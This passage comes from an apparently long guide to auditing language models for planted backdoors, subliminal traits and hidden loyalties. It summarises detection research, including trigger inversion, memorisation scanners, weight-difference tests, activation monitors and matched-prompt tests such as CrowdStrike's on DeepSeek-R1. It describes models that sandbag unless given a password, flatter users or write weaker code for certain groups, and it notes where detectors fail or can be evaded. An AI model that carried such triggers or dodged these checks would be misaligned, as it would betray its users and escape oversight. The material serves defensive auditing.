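| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are impressive, given that a keyword search and a GPT-4o reviewer found nothing. The third gets the direction right but would have badly misled anyone about the size. The last is simply wrong, and Wang and colleagues don't know why. (Training on ordinary data also wiped out the preference for New York, so the hidden content may not have caused the drop.)

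An auditor would also get worse results than these. Wang and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the one that gave the best result. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't choose α this way. Every example in the biased datasets came from a biased source, whereas 250 planted tickets would make up 0.5% of the help desk's average, and their effect might well be too small to detect.

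#### What preference data teaches

Preference data needs a different treatment because a model learns from the difference between the preferred reply and the rejected one. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, runs both replies through a model whose internal concepts it has already labelled. It then looks for concepts that separate the preferred replies from the rejected ones, and uses them to predict how training will change a model. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the predicted changes accounted for about 90% of the variation in what models learned (R² = 0.9).

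The company applied this to Dolci, an open set of about 260,000 preference pairs. One cluster rewarded replies that went along with harmful requests framed as fiction, and training on the set made models more willing to answer such requests. Another taught models to offer links on sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented. A third led models to gush over nonsensical physics questions, although general tests for flattery showed no change. Nobody appears to have planted these patterns, and a company would have had little reason to test how a model responds to nonsensical physics questions.

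To test the method, Goodfire altered some of the data so that a trained model brought up goblins in about half of its replies. The method found the goblins and removed their effect, but it only partly fixed the invented links and couldn't fully remove the physics flattery. Movva (2026) provides independent support in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, which describes preference data through similar readable features. Movva found that users of the chatbot-comparison site LMArena tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic replies. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

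#### Trial training

The most direct way to predict what data will do to a model is to train one on it in isolation and test the result. This can be quick for a fine-tuning set. Wang and colleagues' full training run for the panda preference took 42 minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with seven and a half minutes for their prediction. A company with 50,000 short tickets can probably do the full training run, and if so, that is preferable to a simulation.

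For a large corpus, developers have to limit the cost of a trial by training a small model on part of the data, but the smaller model and the partial data can each hide a planted rule. Suppose 250 of the 50,000 tickets are bad. A random tenth would contain about 25 of them, which may be too few to plant a backdoor, so the trial model could lack a backdoor that a model trained on the full set would have. It is better to train on all the data from one source, which keeps the planted items together. A smaller model also starts from different weights, so a trial on it is weak evidence about subliminal learning in the model that the company will use.

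Pallakonda and colleagues found that whether a backdoor takes hold can depend on chance, so the auditor should repeat the training run a few times and put the same prepared questions to each trained model and to the base model. A backdoor with a narrow trigger will still go undetected unless one of those questions contains the trigger.

### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

When a trained model gives a strange reply, the auditor may want to know which examples caused it. The quickest step is to search the training data for the reply's wording. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and its OLMoTrace tool finds long word-for-word matches between a model's reply and that data within seconds. At the help desk, an ordinary text search for "Mind the step!" would immediately find the 300 tickets. A match shows that the phrase was in the model's training data,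 though a common phrase could have come from anywhere. Finding no match proves very little, as Bouaziz and colleagues' secret responses showed.

Influence functions estimate the effect of an example whether or not its wording matches. They answer the question of how much the model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more:

I(z, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is one training example, such as a ticket.
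- φ is a number that measures the behaviour. If φ is the log-probability of the strange reply, a positive result means the ticket made that reply more likely.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's error on the ticket. It gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the total training error curves around the finished weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into the distance they would actually move. Where the error curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place.
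- ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour. It gives the change in the strange reply's log-probability as each weight moves.

For a model with a single weight, if ∇L(z) = −2, H = 4 and ∇φ = 3, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. This is positive, so this ticket pushes the model towards the strange reply.

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store, so researchers approximate it. Each new question also requires recomputing the gradients of all the training examples, as *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out. An earlier method called TRAK compresses each gradient by random projection into a much shorter list of numbers, which the auditor can store and reuse for later questions.

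Kowal and colleagues found that a standard influence function took 1,161 seconds to process 1,000 examples. At that rate, the help desk's tickets would take about 16 hours, and a pretraining corpus of 150 million documents would take more than five years on the same hardware. For large corpora, an auditor would therefore have to narrow the search to a few suspect sources first.

Influence functions can give disappointing results even when there is enough compute to run them. They often favour examples that share words with the strange reply over examples that share its meaning, and Kowal and colleagues cite work in which simple word matching did as well or better at tracing facts. They therefore replace the single reply with a persona vector, so that φ measures how strongly the model shows the trait. They tested this on four datasets in which half of the examples were faulty, such as bad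 medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced malicious answers more with their method than with the standard one. Scores based on the vector alone, which are much faster to compute, often did nearly as well, and Kowal and colleagues show that they roughly approximate the same formula without the Hessian. The task was easy for all of these methods, though, because half of the data was bad.

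#### Leaving out whole sources

An exact answer requires retraining without the suspect data. Doing this for each ticket would take 50,000 training runs, but a company that recorded its sources can leave out one source at a time. A source's effect is the rate of the strange behaviour with all the data minus the rate without that source. With five sources, the help desk would need 18 runs if it trained each version three times, including the one with all the data. If two sources contain the same planted rule, leaving out either one changes little, so the auditor may have to leave out both.

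Influence scores and retraining also work well together. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a harmful behaviour that emerged on its own during the OLMo 2 models' preference training. The company ranked the preference pairs by their estimated effect, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and repeated the training from the checkpoint before preference training. The same kind of retraining can confirm a suspected cause.

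### Madl's three routes

In June 2026, Madl asked which of these checks can work at all for subliminal learning, and found that it depends on the part of the network through which the trait reaches the student. The proposed screen is called coverage. Before training the student, the auditor computes two directions in the space of weights: d₀, the first step that the student would take on the teacher's data, and u, the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when it acquired the trait. Coverage is the cosine of the angle between them:

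coverage = cos(d₀, u)

The score is 1 if the student would move in exactly the same direction as the teacher did and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. Computing it requires the teacher's weights from before and after the teacher acquired the trait, which an outside supplier may refuse to provide.

#### The digit network

In the digit network, the trait travels through the inner weights, and coverage predicts transfer very well. Madl trained students on 54 kinds of noise and compared coverage with how well each student then recognised digits. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was about 0.95. Madl also wrote down predictions for five new kinds of noise before training any student on them. For noise with only fine detail, coverage predicted an accuracy of 81.5% and the actual figure was 82.5%, although intuition suggested that little would transfer.

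#### A favourite word

Language models behaved differently. Madl gave teachers a strong preference for one word, such as "seven" or "owl", and trained students to copy the teachers' word probabilities with that word excluded from training. The excluded word's probability still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50% in a Pythia model and 60% in a Qwen model. The same happened with ten brand names, which reached 40% on average. (If a name took more than one token, only its first token transferred.)

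The preference travels through the table that a model uses to turn its inner activity into words. Related words have similar rows in that table, so when the student copies a raised probability for "eight" and "nine", it also raises the probability of "seven". After Madl edited the row for "seven" to remove the overlap with its neighbours, the leakage fell more than 500-fold and the model otherwise worked as before. An equally large random edit had no effect.

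This kind of transfer doesn't need a shared starting point, because different models develop similar word tables. A Pythia teacher passed its word to a RedPajama student from a separate pretraining run just as effectively as to a Pythia student. This is an exception to Banerjee's rule that subliminal learning requires a shared base model, so a company can't dismiss the risk just because its teacher and student come from different developers.

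Coverage isn't a usable screen here. On one Pythia model, it happened to separate the traits that transferred from those that didn't, but changing the student's starting weights lowered the coverage without lowering the transfer. On Qwen, it did no better than chance. A check after training worked much better. Madl compared the finished student with clean students and ranked words by how abnormally their probability had risen. The planted word was among the top five for all 32 students tested in each of the two model families.

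#### A habit of flattery

For the third trait, a conditional habit, a teacher learned to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true. Madl excluded words of agreement and correction from the student's training. To rule out a student that simply said yes more often, Madl measured how much more its agreement rose for false claims than for true ones. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. Excluding all the neighbouring words as well lowered that only to 59%, though the same step had nearly eliminated the favourite-word trait. The habit evidently travels through the inner weights, as in the digit network, but coverage was low and barely varied, so Madl couldn't use it to rank the risks.

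Madl concludes that four kinds of audit miss this type of trait: a screen before training, a scan of the finished model with a targeted repair, an active probe, and a general block that doesn't require knowing the trait. The scan flagged the flattering student, but removing the flagged words left the flattery unchanged. Madl ran the active probe on a related model that complied with restricted requests only when it saw a secret trigger. In one of two model families, that model was harder than a clean one to talk into complying without the trigger, so the probe made it look safer.

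The evidence for the flattery result is weaker than the evidence for the digit network. It rests on about 20 factual claims and on models with at most 4 billion weights. The training prompts also contained factual claims for the student to react to, so the data was more closely related to the trait than random numbers are. Madl concludes only that these particular audits failed and leaves open whether a better one could succeed.

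#### Why a clean result can mislead

A screen can be accurate in one setting and nearly useless in another, and an auditor can't tell from its score which is the case. In Madl's Qwen test, 40% of the traits transferred, and coverage missed 70% of those at a false-positive rate of 20%. Out of 100 traits, it would pass 28 of the 40 that transfer and 48 of the 60 that don't. So 37% of the traits that passed would still transfer, compared with 40% of all traits. In the digit network, coverage had no misses at the same false-positive rate. An auditor who knew only that result would put too much trust in a pass for the Qwen student.

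The word scan carries the same risk. It detects favourite words almost perfectly, but a clean scan provides no evidence about flattery. No test can yet predict which route an unknown trait would take, so the audit report should state which kinds of trait each check has caught in a comparable model.

### Choosing a method

The costs in the table are for the help desk's 50,000 tickets, at the speeds that Kowal and colleagues measured where a time appears.

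| Situation | Method to try first | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with a named trait in mind | Persona-vector scores on the model to be trained | 2 hours |
| Before training, with no particular suspicion | Trial training on the full set, then broad questions | Several training runs |
| Preference pairs, with no particular suspicion | Concepts that separate preferred from rejected replies | One pass through the data, plus a model with labelled concepts |
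| After training, with a strange reply to explain | Text search, then influence functions | Seconds, then 16 hours |
| After training, with good records of sources | Retraining without one source at a time | 18 training runs for five sources |
| Synthetic data from a teacher that the auditor doesn't trust | A word scan after training; for habits, a different teacher | Several clean students for comparison, or new data |

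An auditor who can only query someone else's model through an API cannot use any of these methods and has to test the model's behaviour instead. With the data but not the weights, the auditor can still search the text and, if the supplier offers fine-tuning as a service, run trials through it.

For the help desk, trial training is the best use of the first day, because the company will train on the tickets anyway and can keep the model if it passes. Persona-vector scores for flattery and for the two or three laptop makers it buys from would add a few hours. The company should use influence functions only if a strange reply turns up. If it can't find out who built the teacher or what instructions the teacher had, regenerating the synthetic tickets with a teacher it trusts will probably take less work than trying to prove the existing ones harmless.

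## Searching a model's weights and activity for triggers

The help desk's downloaded model came without its training data, so the auditor can't screen that data or trace a strange reply back to it. But the company has the model's weights, so it can run the model as often as it likes and record its activity at every layer. The auditor is trying to recover the trigger, because anyone can then type it in and see the payload.

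An auditor can find only the shortest triggers by guessing. A small model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and trying each one at 1,000 prompts a second would take under a minute. Trying every two-token phrase would take about a month, and trying every four-token phrase nearly 200 million years. The auditor would also need a way to recognise the payload in each reply.

Ordinary prompts rarely activate a backdoor. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a test in which 75 backdoored models each received 1,000 prompts without the trigger. Fifty-nine never produced the payload, and none produced it more than five times. The accidental activations came from a few prompts that affected several models, such as a request to name the emotion in a sentence. An auditor who asks such a model 400 prepared questions will therefore usually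 not see the payload.

An auditor doesn't need to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random selections of its tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger produced the payload about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion weights often responded to three of the five tokens, while a Phi model was harder to trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words could also activate planted backdoors, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. There are still far too many three-token phrases to try them all, so a practical search has to narrow the candidates first.

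### What the TrojAI programme found

Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers before they turned to language models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop detectors for finished models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report.

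In each round, NIST trained clean and backdoored models and released some of them for practice. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, which NIST ran on its machines against models the teams had never seen. The machines had no network connection during a test, and nobody could examine the hidden models by hand. The rounds began with images in June 2020 and later covered text, game-playing agents, malware detection and, from April 2024, large language models.

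The teams settled on two kinds of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from a possible payload. For an image classifier, it takes each label in turn and searches for a small change that makes the model give that label to almost any picture.

Trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, and Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, especially as models grew. But it needs much more computation than weight analysis and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Weight analysis was faster and worked best on small models when the team had other models to compare them with. On large models, a backdoor changed the weights too little to stand out.

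Teams measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. In the April 2024 round, two teams' trigger-inversion detectors reached 1.00 on language models.

That round was easier than a real audit. The triggers and payloads were fixed phrases, and NIST included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later ran the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on language models with less reliable backdoors. Their results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. This weakness matters because an attacker whose model has thousands of users may be content with a trigger that works half the time. In an earlier round on question-answering models, though, the median detector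 lost less than 0.05 of AUC when the backdoors were less reliable.

Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis and say traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. This judgement is partly about scale, since the programme did not cover models with more than 7 billion weights.

TrojAI also found many "natural trojans", triggers that nobody planted. A classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may label almost anything on grass as a cow. Trigger inversion finds such shortcuts as readily as planted triggers, and they caused many of the false positives. The help desk's "Mind the step!" is a similar accident. A recovered trigger therefore shows that the model has an exploitable rule, but not that anyone planted it.

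Detectors were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the suspect models, and many worked poorly outside the round they were built for. Combining detectors from different teams worked better on the test models than combining several from one team, presumably because detectors from different teams had fewer errors in common.

### Working backwards from a known payload

Accidental triggers are a particular problem in language models, because many phrases can produce the same unwanted behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues studied this in a few hundred backdoored models for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows the payload but has no training data. Knowing the payload makes the task easier, though it is disputed whether an auditor needs to know it.

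One payload made the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The researchers first tried a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens, one at a time. In most models, the planted single-token trigger was among the most effective, but many other tokens also got the model to comply. In one Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. The poisoned training had made the models easier to jailbreak in general, so the test could show that something was wrong but not which token the attacker had chosen.

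They then tried gradient-based prompt search. The software starts with an arbitrary string, uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the payload more likely, keeps the swaps that work, and repeats. This found effective jailbreaks but none of the planted triggers. A version that also used the model's internal refusal signal found better jailbreaks but still recovered none of the triggers.

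The search fails because it rewards any string that produces the payload, and a general jailbreak does that just as well as the trigger does. Gradient-based methods also did poorly in the earlier Trojan Detection Challenge, where they recovered planted triggers from small Pythia models with a recall of about 0.16, roughly what randomly sampled sentences achieved.

Hughes and colleagues got further by measuring curvature, or how the gradient changes. They used it to estimate how much each token changes the model's reliance on the weights that produce a refusal. They reasoned that a jailbreak weakens the refusal, while a planted trigger disconnects it from those weights. A scan that combined this measure with the refusal signal recovered 42% of the planted triggers, up from 0%, but these were fairly simple backdoors whose payload the researchers knew.

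Triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are harder still to find because a user can express them in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known payload and searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce it, then tried to work out what those changes meant. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

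### Making the model repeat its training text

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload. It gets its candidates from text that the model has memorised. In their test models, fine-tuning had fixed the poisoned examples in memory more firmly than the clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens the user's turn, and let it continue. With no question to answer, it often produces something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings for how the model chooses its words.
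2. Remove standard text and duplicates, group similar outputs, and look for short strings that occur in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping strings into longer ones and keep those from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Put each in front of three simple questions, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten most suspicious candidates.
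4. Put those ten in front of 24 other questions and compare the answers with the model's normal ones. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, flag the model.

The score in the third step is an average over the three questions:

score = γA + δH + ζD

A lower score is more suspicious. The three parts are:

- A measures attention, the mechanism that sets how much the model uses each earlier token when it processes a later one. It is the average attention from the question's tokens to the candidate's tokens. This is low for a trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the question.
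- H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the start of the answer. If 16 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 4 bits. If one token is nearly certain, it is close to 0, as happens when a trigger forces a fixed reply.
- D is the average log-probability of the answer that the model gave without the candidate. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

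The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. The full entropy term also penalises candidates that only make the model end its answer immediately or repeat one token. Because of the tolerance for near misses, which isn't part of the score, a partly recovered trigger is often enough for the fourth step.

#### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a fixed payload, a hostile sentence repeated over and over. It detected 36 of them, including all 12 Phi-4-mini models but only 4 of 6 small Qwen models. In the five misses, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step ranked it below the top ten. A rival scanner that was given the exact payload detected only a third of the Phi-4-mini models.

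The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is too small a sample to rule out a high false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

In a harder test, the payload was insecure code, which can take many forms. The scanner looked for candidate triggers that at least doubled the rate of security flaws, and it detected five of the six backdoored models. One recovered phrase didn't resemble the planted trigger but still greatly increased the number of flaws.

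These tests covered models with up to 14 billion weights. All of the backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the scanner would find one that a model learned from 250 documents in pretraining. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

Detection also depends on the payload. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a test model that answers every question normally but includes a fact or comparison about whales when it sees the trigger. Its answers to 24 different questions would still differ from one another, so the check for identical answers might well fail to flag it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that auditors could write other checks for the fourth step, but they would have to think of them first.

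The help desk would have the same problem with "Mind the step!", because adding those three words to two answers hardly makes them alike. But the phrase might well appear among the repeated strings from the second step, so the auditor should read those strings even if the scanner passes the model. The raw output needs the same protection as the tickets, because it may contain memorised employee details.

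### Reading the trigger from the change in weights

The scanner runs the suspect model hundreds of times. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovers part of a trigger without running the model. For this method, the auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the trusted base model it was fine-tuned from, and several clean fine-tunes of the same base.

In Khilar's main example, a small model answers questions about capital cities. Users often suggest a wrong answer, and the model normally corrects them, but it agrees with them if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". The test has to find this phrase among 49,152 tokens, with no prior information that a backdoor exists.

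The method first subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning, ΔW. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a token, the parts of the early layers that read that token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token k, Khilar calculates

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches a layer, measured on the trusted base model. Multiplying it by ΔW gives the change in what the layer computes for that token, and the double bars give the size of that change. The average is over the layer's input matrices.

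This ranking is almost useless on its own. Any fine-tuning of a given base model affects some tokens more than others, whatever the training data. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The mean μ and standard deviation s come from comparing clean fine-tunes with one another. Suppose "answer" scores 9 in the suspect model and "ledger" scores 3. If "answer" averages 9 in the clean comparisons and "ledger" averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then "answer" gets a z of 0 and "ledger" gets a z of 10.

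The test ranks tokens by their highest z across the early layers and returns the top one that consists of at least three letters. For the example model, it returned "ledger". The auditor still has to try phrases containing that word, but this search is far smaller than the original one.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before making the triggers for the final test. The procedure then returned a token from the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model designs with under half a billion weights each. In a separate comparison, the standardised score found the trigger in all three cases and the raw score found it in none.

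The result is impressive but narrow, because every backdoor had the same payload and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. By comparison, 250 bad tickets would be 0.5% of the help desk's data. Backdoors may also be much harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion, which is consistent with TrojAI's experience. An attacker who knows the test can also defeat it.

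Differences in training can also cause false alarms. The test at first flagged two of six clean models because they had trained at a lower learning rate than the comparison models. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, the test flagged none of the six.

Resetting the weights that revealed the trigger isn't a reliable way to repair a model. When Khilar restored all of them to their base values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the test found the trigger even though later training had destroyed the backdoor. The changes in those weights are evidence of what the model learned, but the behaviour evidently depends on other weights too.

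### Comparing the suspect with a clean copy of its habits

Microsoft's scanner and Khilar's test both look for particular tokens, but a backdoor that responds to a topic or an attitude may not depend on any particular token. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) instead look for the kinds of prompt that produce unusual activity inside the suspect model.

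They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy, called the reference, learns how the suspect normally processes text. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and adds up the differences in their activity h over all the layers:

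difference(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

A related score compares only the direction of the activity, not its size. On prompts with unusually high scores, the suspect model does something the reference model never learned.

One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A language model that was given no information about any backdoor wrote 518 groups of ten prompts, and the researchers scored each group. None contained the exact trigger. The group about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and the group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list would have a good idea of what to test next.

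The method's main advantage is that prompts merely related to the trigger also stand out. Across eight backdoored models, prompts containing the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. The method also detected a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests unless it saw a password. The signal was much weaker in tests for political censorship in two Chinese models, and in one of them the relevant prompts did not stand out.

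Microsoft's scanner requires that a model has memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues also checked one of their own backdoored models for this memorisation and found only weak evidence of it, so a search for repeated strings might well miss this backdoor.

The comparison has the opposite weakness. An arbitrary password has no related topics, so ordinary prompts won't lead the auditor to it. Differences unrelated to backdoors can also produce high scores. For example, harmful requests will score high if the public model and the suspect learned to refuse them differently. The researchers chose a few of the prompt groups for their closeness to a trigger, so an auditor's own collection might work less well. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

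A high score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has a trigger, since even a clean model would have a top 5%. Examining the top 5% of the 518 groups would mean checking 26 groups. The next step is to give the suspect model more prompts from those groups and read its outputs.

### Choosing a search for the help desk

| Search | What it needs besides the suspect's weights | Backdoors it suits |
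|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Nothing | A fixed phrase that produces a fixed reply |
| Weight changes | The base model and about six clean fine-tunes | A trigger with a distinctive word, in a small model |
| Activity compared with a reference | A clean public model and varied prompts | A topic, situation or attitude |
| Curvature | A known payload | A short trigger that stops the model from refusing |

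The company should first search the downloaded model for memorised text, because this requires no other models. It should then train a reference model and compare the two models' activity, especially on questions about computers, since the assistant will mostly answer these. The prompts should also cover the company's own products, offices and senior staff. For example, a question about meeting rooms might reveal that the model treats the third-floor room differently from the others.

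The company can use the downloaded model as the base when it checks the weights of its fine-tuned assistant for rules learned from the tickets. Because Khilar tested only very small models, the company should treat a result on a larger one as at most a lead to investigate.

### Detecting a trigger at the moment of use

If the search finds nothing, the company can still monitor the model's activity while employees use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding a trigger from noticing that one has just taken effect. A monitor doesn't have to search billions of phrases, because the user or a retrieved page supplies the trigger.

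The simplest monitor is a linear probe, built the same way as Anthropic's persona vectors. Testers take a layer's average activity when the payload is about to appear and subtract its average activity when it isn't. For each new prompt, the monitor calculates the dot product of this difference and the layer's current activity, and raises an alarm if the product exceeds a threshold.

Reese and colleagues tested such probes on 40 language models from TrojAI. They used the best layer for each backdoor and got a median AUC of 0.993. The signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers, so a monitor could in principle stop the assistant before it wrote any text or reset a password.

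The probes' accuracy depended strongly on how the backdoor worked. The average AUC was 0.998 when training had placed the payload directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the payload could come anywhere later in the text. Some probes did well at the start of the network only because they recognised a word from the trigger. They did no better than guessing there when the testers also added the trigger's last word to the clean examples.

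These probes needed labelled examples of the trigger at work, which an auditor of an unknown model doesn't have. Anthropic has reported training probes on general pairs of contrasting statements that didn't mention the trigger, and these still detected payloads with an AUC above 0.99. But they were tested on models with a known type of backdoor, and the same probe might fail on another model family or a backdoor built to avoid it.

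Studies of the Gaperon models, whose harmless Latin triggers switch their output to French or German, give reasons to doubt that an auditor without examples of any kind can find triggers by flagging activity that looks abnormal. Earlier work on the models' circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task, found that the triggers use components the models already have for handling those languages. After the switch, much of the activity may look like that of a model writing ordinary French.

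*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies triggers that make Gaperon models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's activity into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They compared prompts containing a trigger with translation requests and ordinary text. Some features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Turning off other features suppressed the language switch, and turning some on produced French or German without a trigger.

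A monitor could therefore detect the trigger reliably if its builders already knew which features to watch. Finding those features without knowing the trigger is much harder. When TrojAI's evaluators trained sparse autoencoders on a backdoored question-answering model, they found no feature they could link to the trigger. The differences they saw on triggered text also appeared on harmless text.

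Backdoors that disable refusals may also be hard to detect from a model's activity. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's activity resemble its activity on a harmless one. A monitor that checks this activity for signs of harm would then classify the request as normal. Hughes and colleagues also measured the strength of the refusal signal in six models, and found that it differed too little between clean and backdoored versions to be used for detection.

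Checking whether a model's activity fits the request may work better than looking for strange activity alone. If an employee asks in English how to connect a printer and the model's components for writing French become active, the request and the activity may each look normal, but they don't match. The help desk could test such a monitor on a Gaperon model, whose triggers are public, before relying on it for the help desk's own assistant.

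## Testing behaviour for hidden triggers and loyalties

A search of the weights can point to a suspicious word or topic, but the auditor still has to test what the model does when a prompt contains it. An auditor without the weights has to start from the model's replies. Ordinary questions rarely set off a backdoor, so the auditor needs to write prompts that test particular suspicions, then compare replies with and without the suspected condition to see whether it changes the model's behaviour.

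Matched prompts provide that comparison. The auditor writes two versions of a request that differ only in the suspected condition, sends both, and repeats this with many requests:

1. List the candidate conditions: names, dates, languages, organisations and file types. The help desk's list would include the laptop makers it buys from, its offices and senior staff, the languages employees write in, the kinds of file they attach, and the date on the assistant's clock.
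2. Write the matched prompts. Swap the condition for something of the same kind, such as another laptop maker, and leave every other word alone.
3. Send the prompts in random order, each in a new conversation, with the same settings and the same version of the model.
4. Score the replies blind. A colleague removes the condition from the replies and shuffles them, so that the scorer can't tell which version of the prompt produced which reply.
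5. Correct for the number of comparisons, because a long list of conditions will produce some differences by luck.
6. Write new prompts for any condition that still stands out, and run the test again.

The swap in step 2 matters because if one prompt names a laptop maker and the other names none, a difference between the replies could simply mean that any brand name changes the reply. Languages are the hardest condition to match, since translation changes every word and most models are weaker in some languages than in others. Asking the base model the same translated questions helps, because a weakness that both models share probably didn't come from the tickets.

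A language model can do the scoring if a person checks its work. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger compared their automated judge with human labels on 50 conversations. The judge disagreed with the labels on five, each time flagging loyal behaviour that wasn't there.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large public test of this kind. CrowdStrike, a US security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself so that filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results.

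The testers wrote 50 coding tasks. In the standing instructions, they told the model whom it was writing code for, sometimes adding a place or a group, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These details were irrelevant to the tasks. The testers tried 121 configurations and sent each task five times under each one, which gave 250 replies per configuration and 30,250 in total. A language model then rated the security of the code. It was 91% accurate on 85 replies that a person had also rated.

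When the instructions had no added words, 19% of the replies contained vulnerable code. When they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points, and an auditor should report both figures. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned.

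DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always fulfilled. In some cases it wrote a detailed plan for the code before refusing. Refusals complicate the scoring because dropping them leaves different tasks in the two halves of the comparison. The audit plan should therefore specify in advance how to count them. Reporting them as a separate outcome is usually the cleanest solution.

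In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked the model to build a complete website for a Uyghur organisation. The model left the administration page open to anyone, and in 35% of attempts it protected passwords badly or not at all. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws. The difference is suggestive, but the requests were for different websites, so they aren't a matched pair.

### How many prompts a difference requires

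Suppose the unwanted behaviour occurs at rate p without the condition and at rate q with it. The number of prompts needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when the condition has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For CrowdStrike's two rates,

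n = 7.85 × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.0067 ≈ 410

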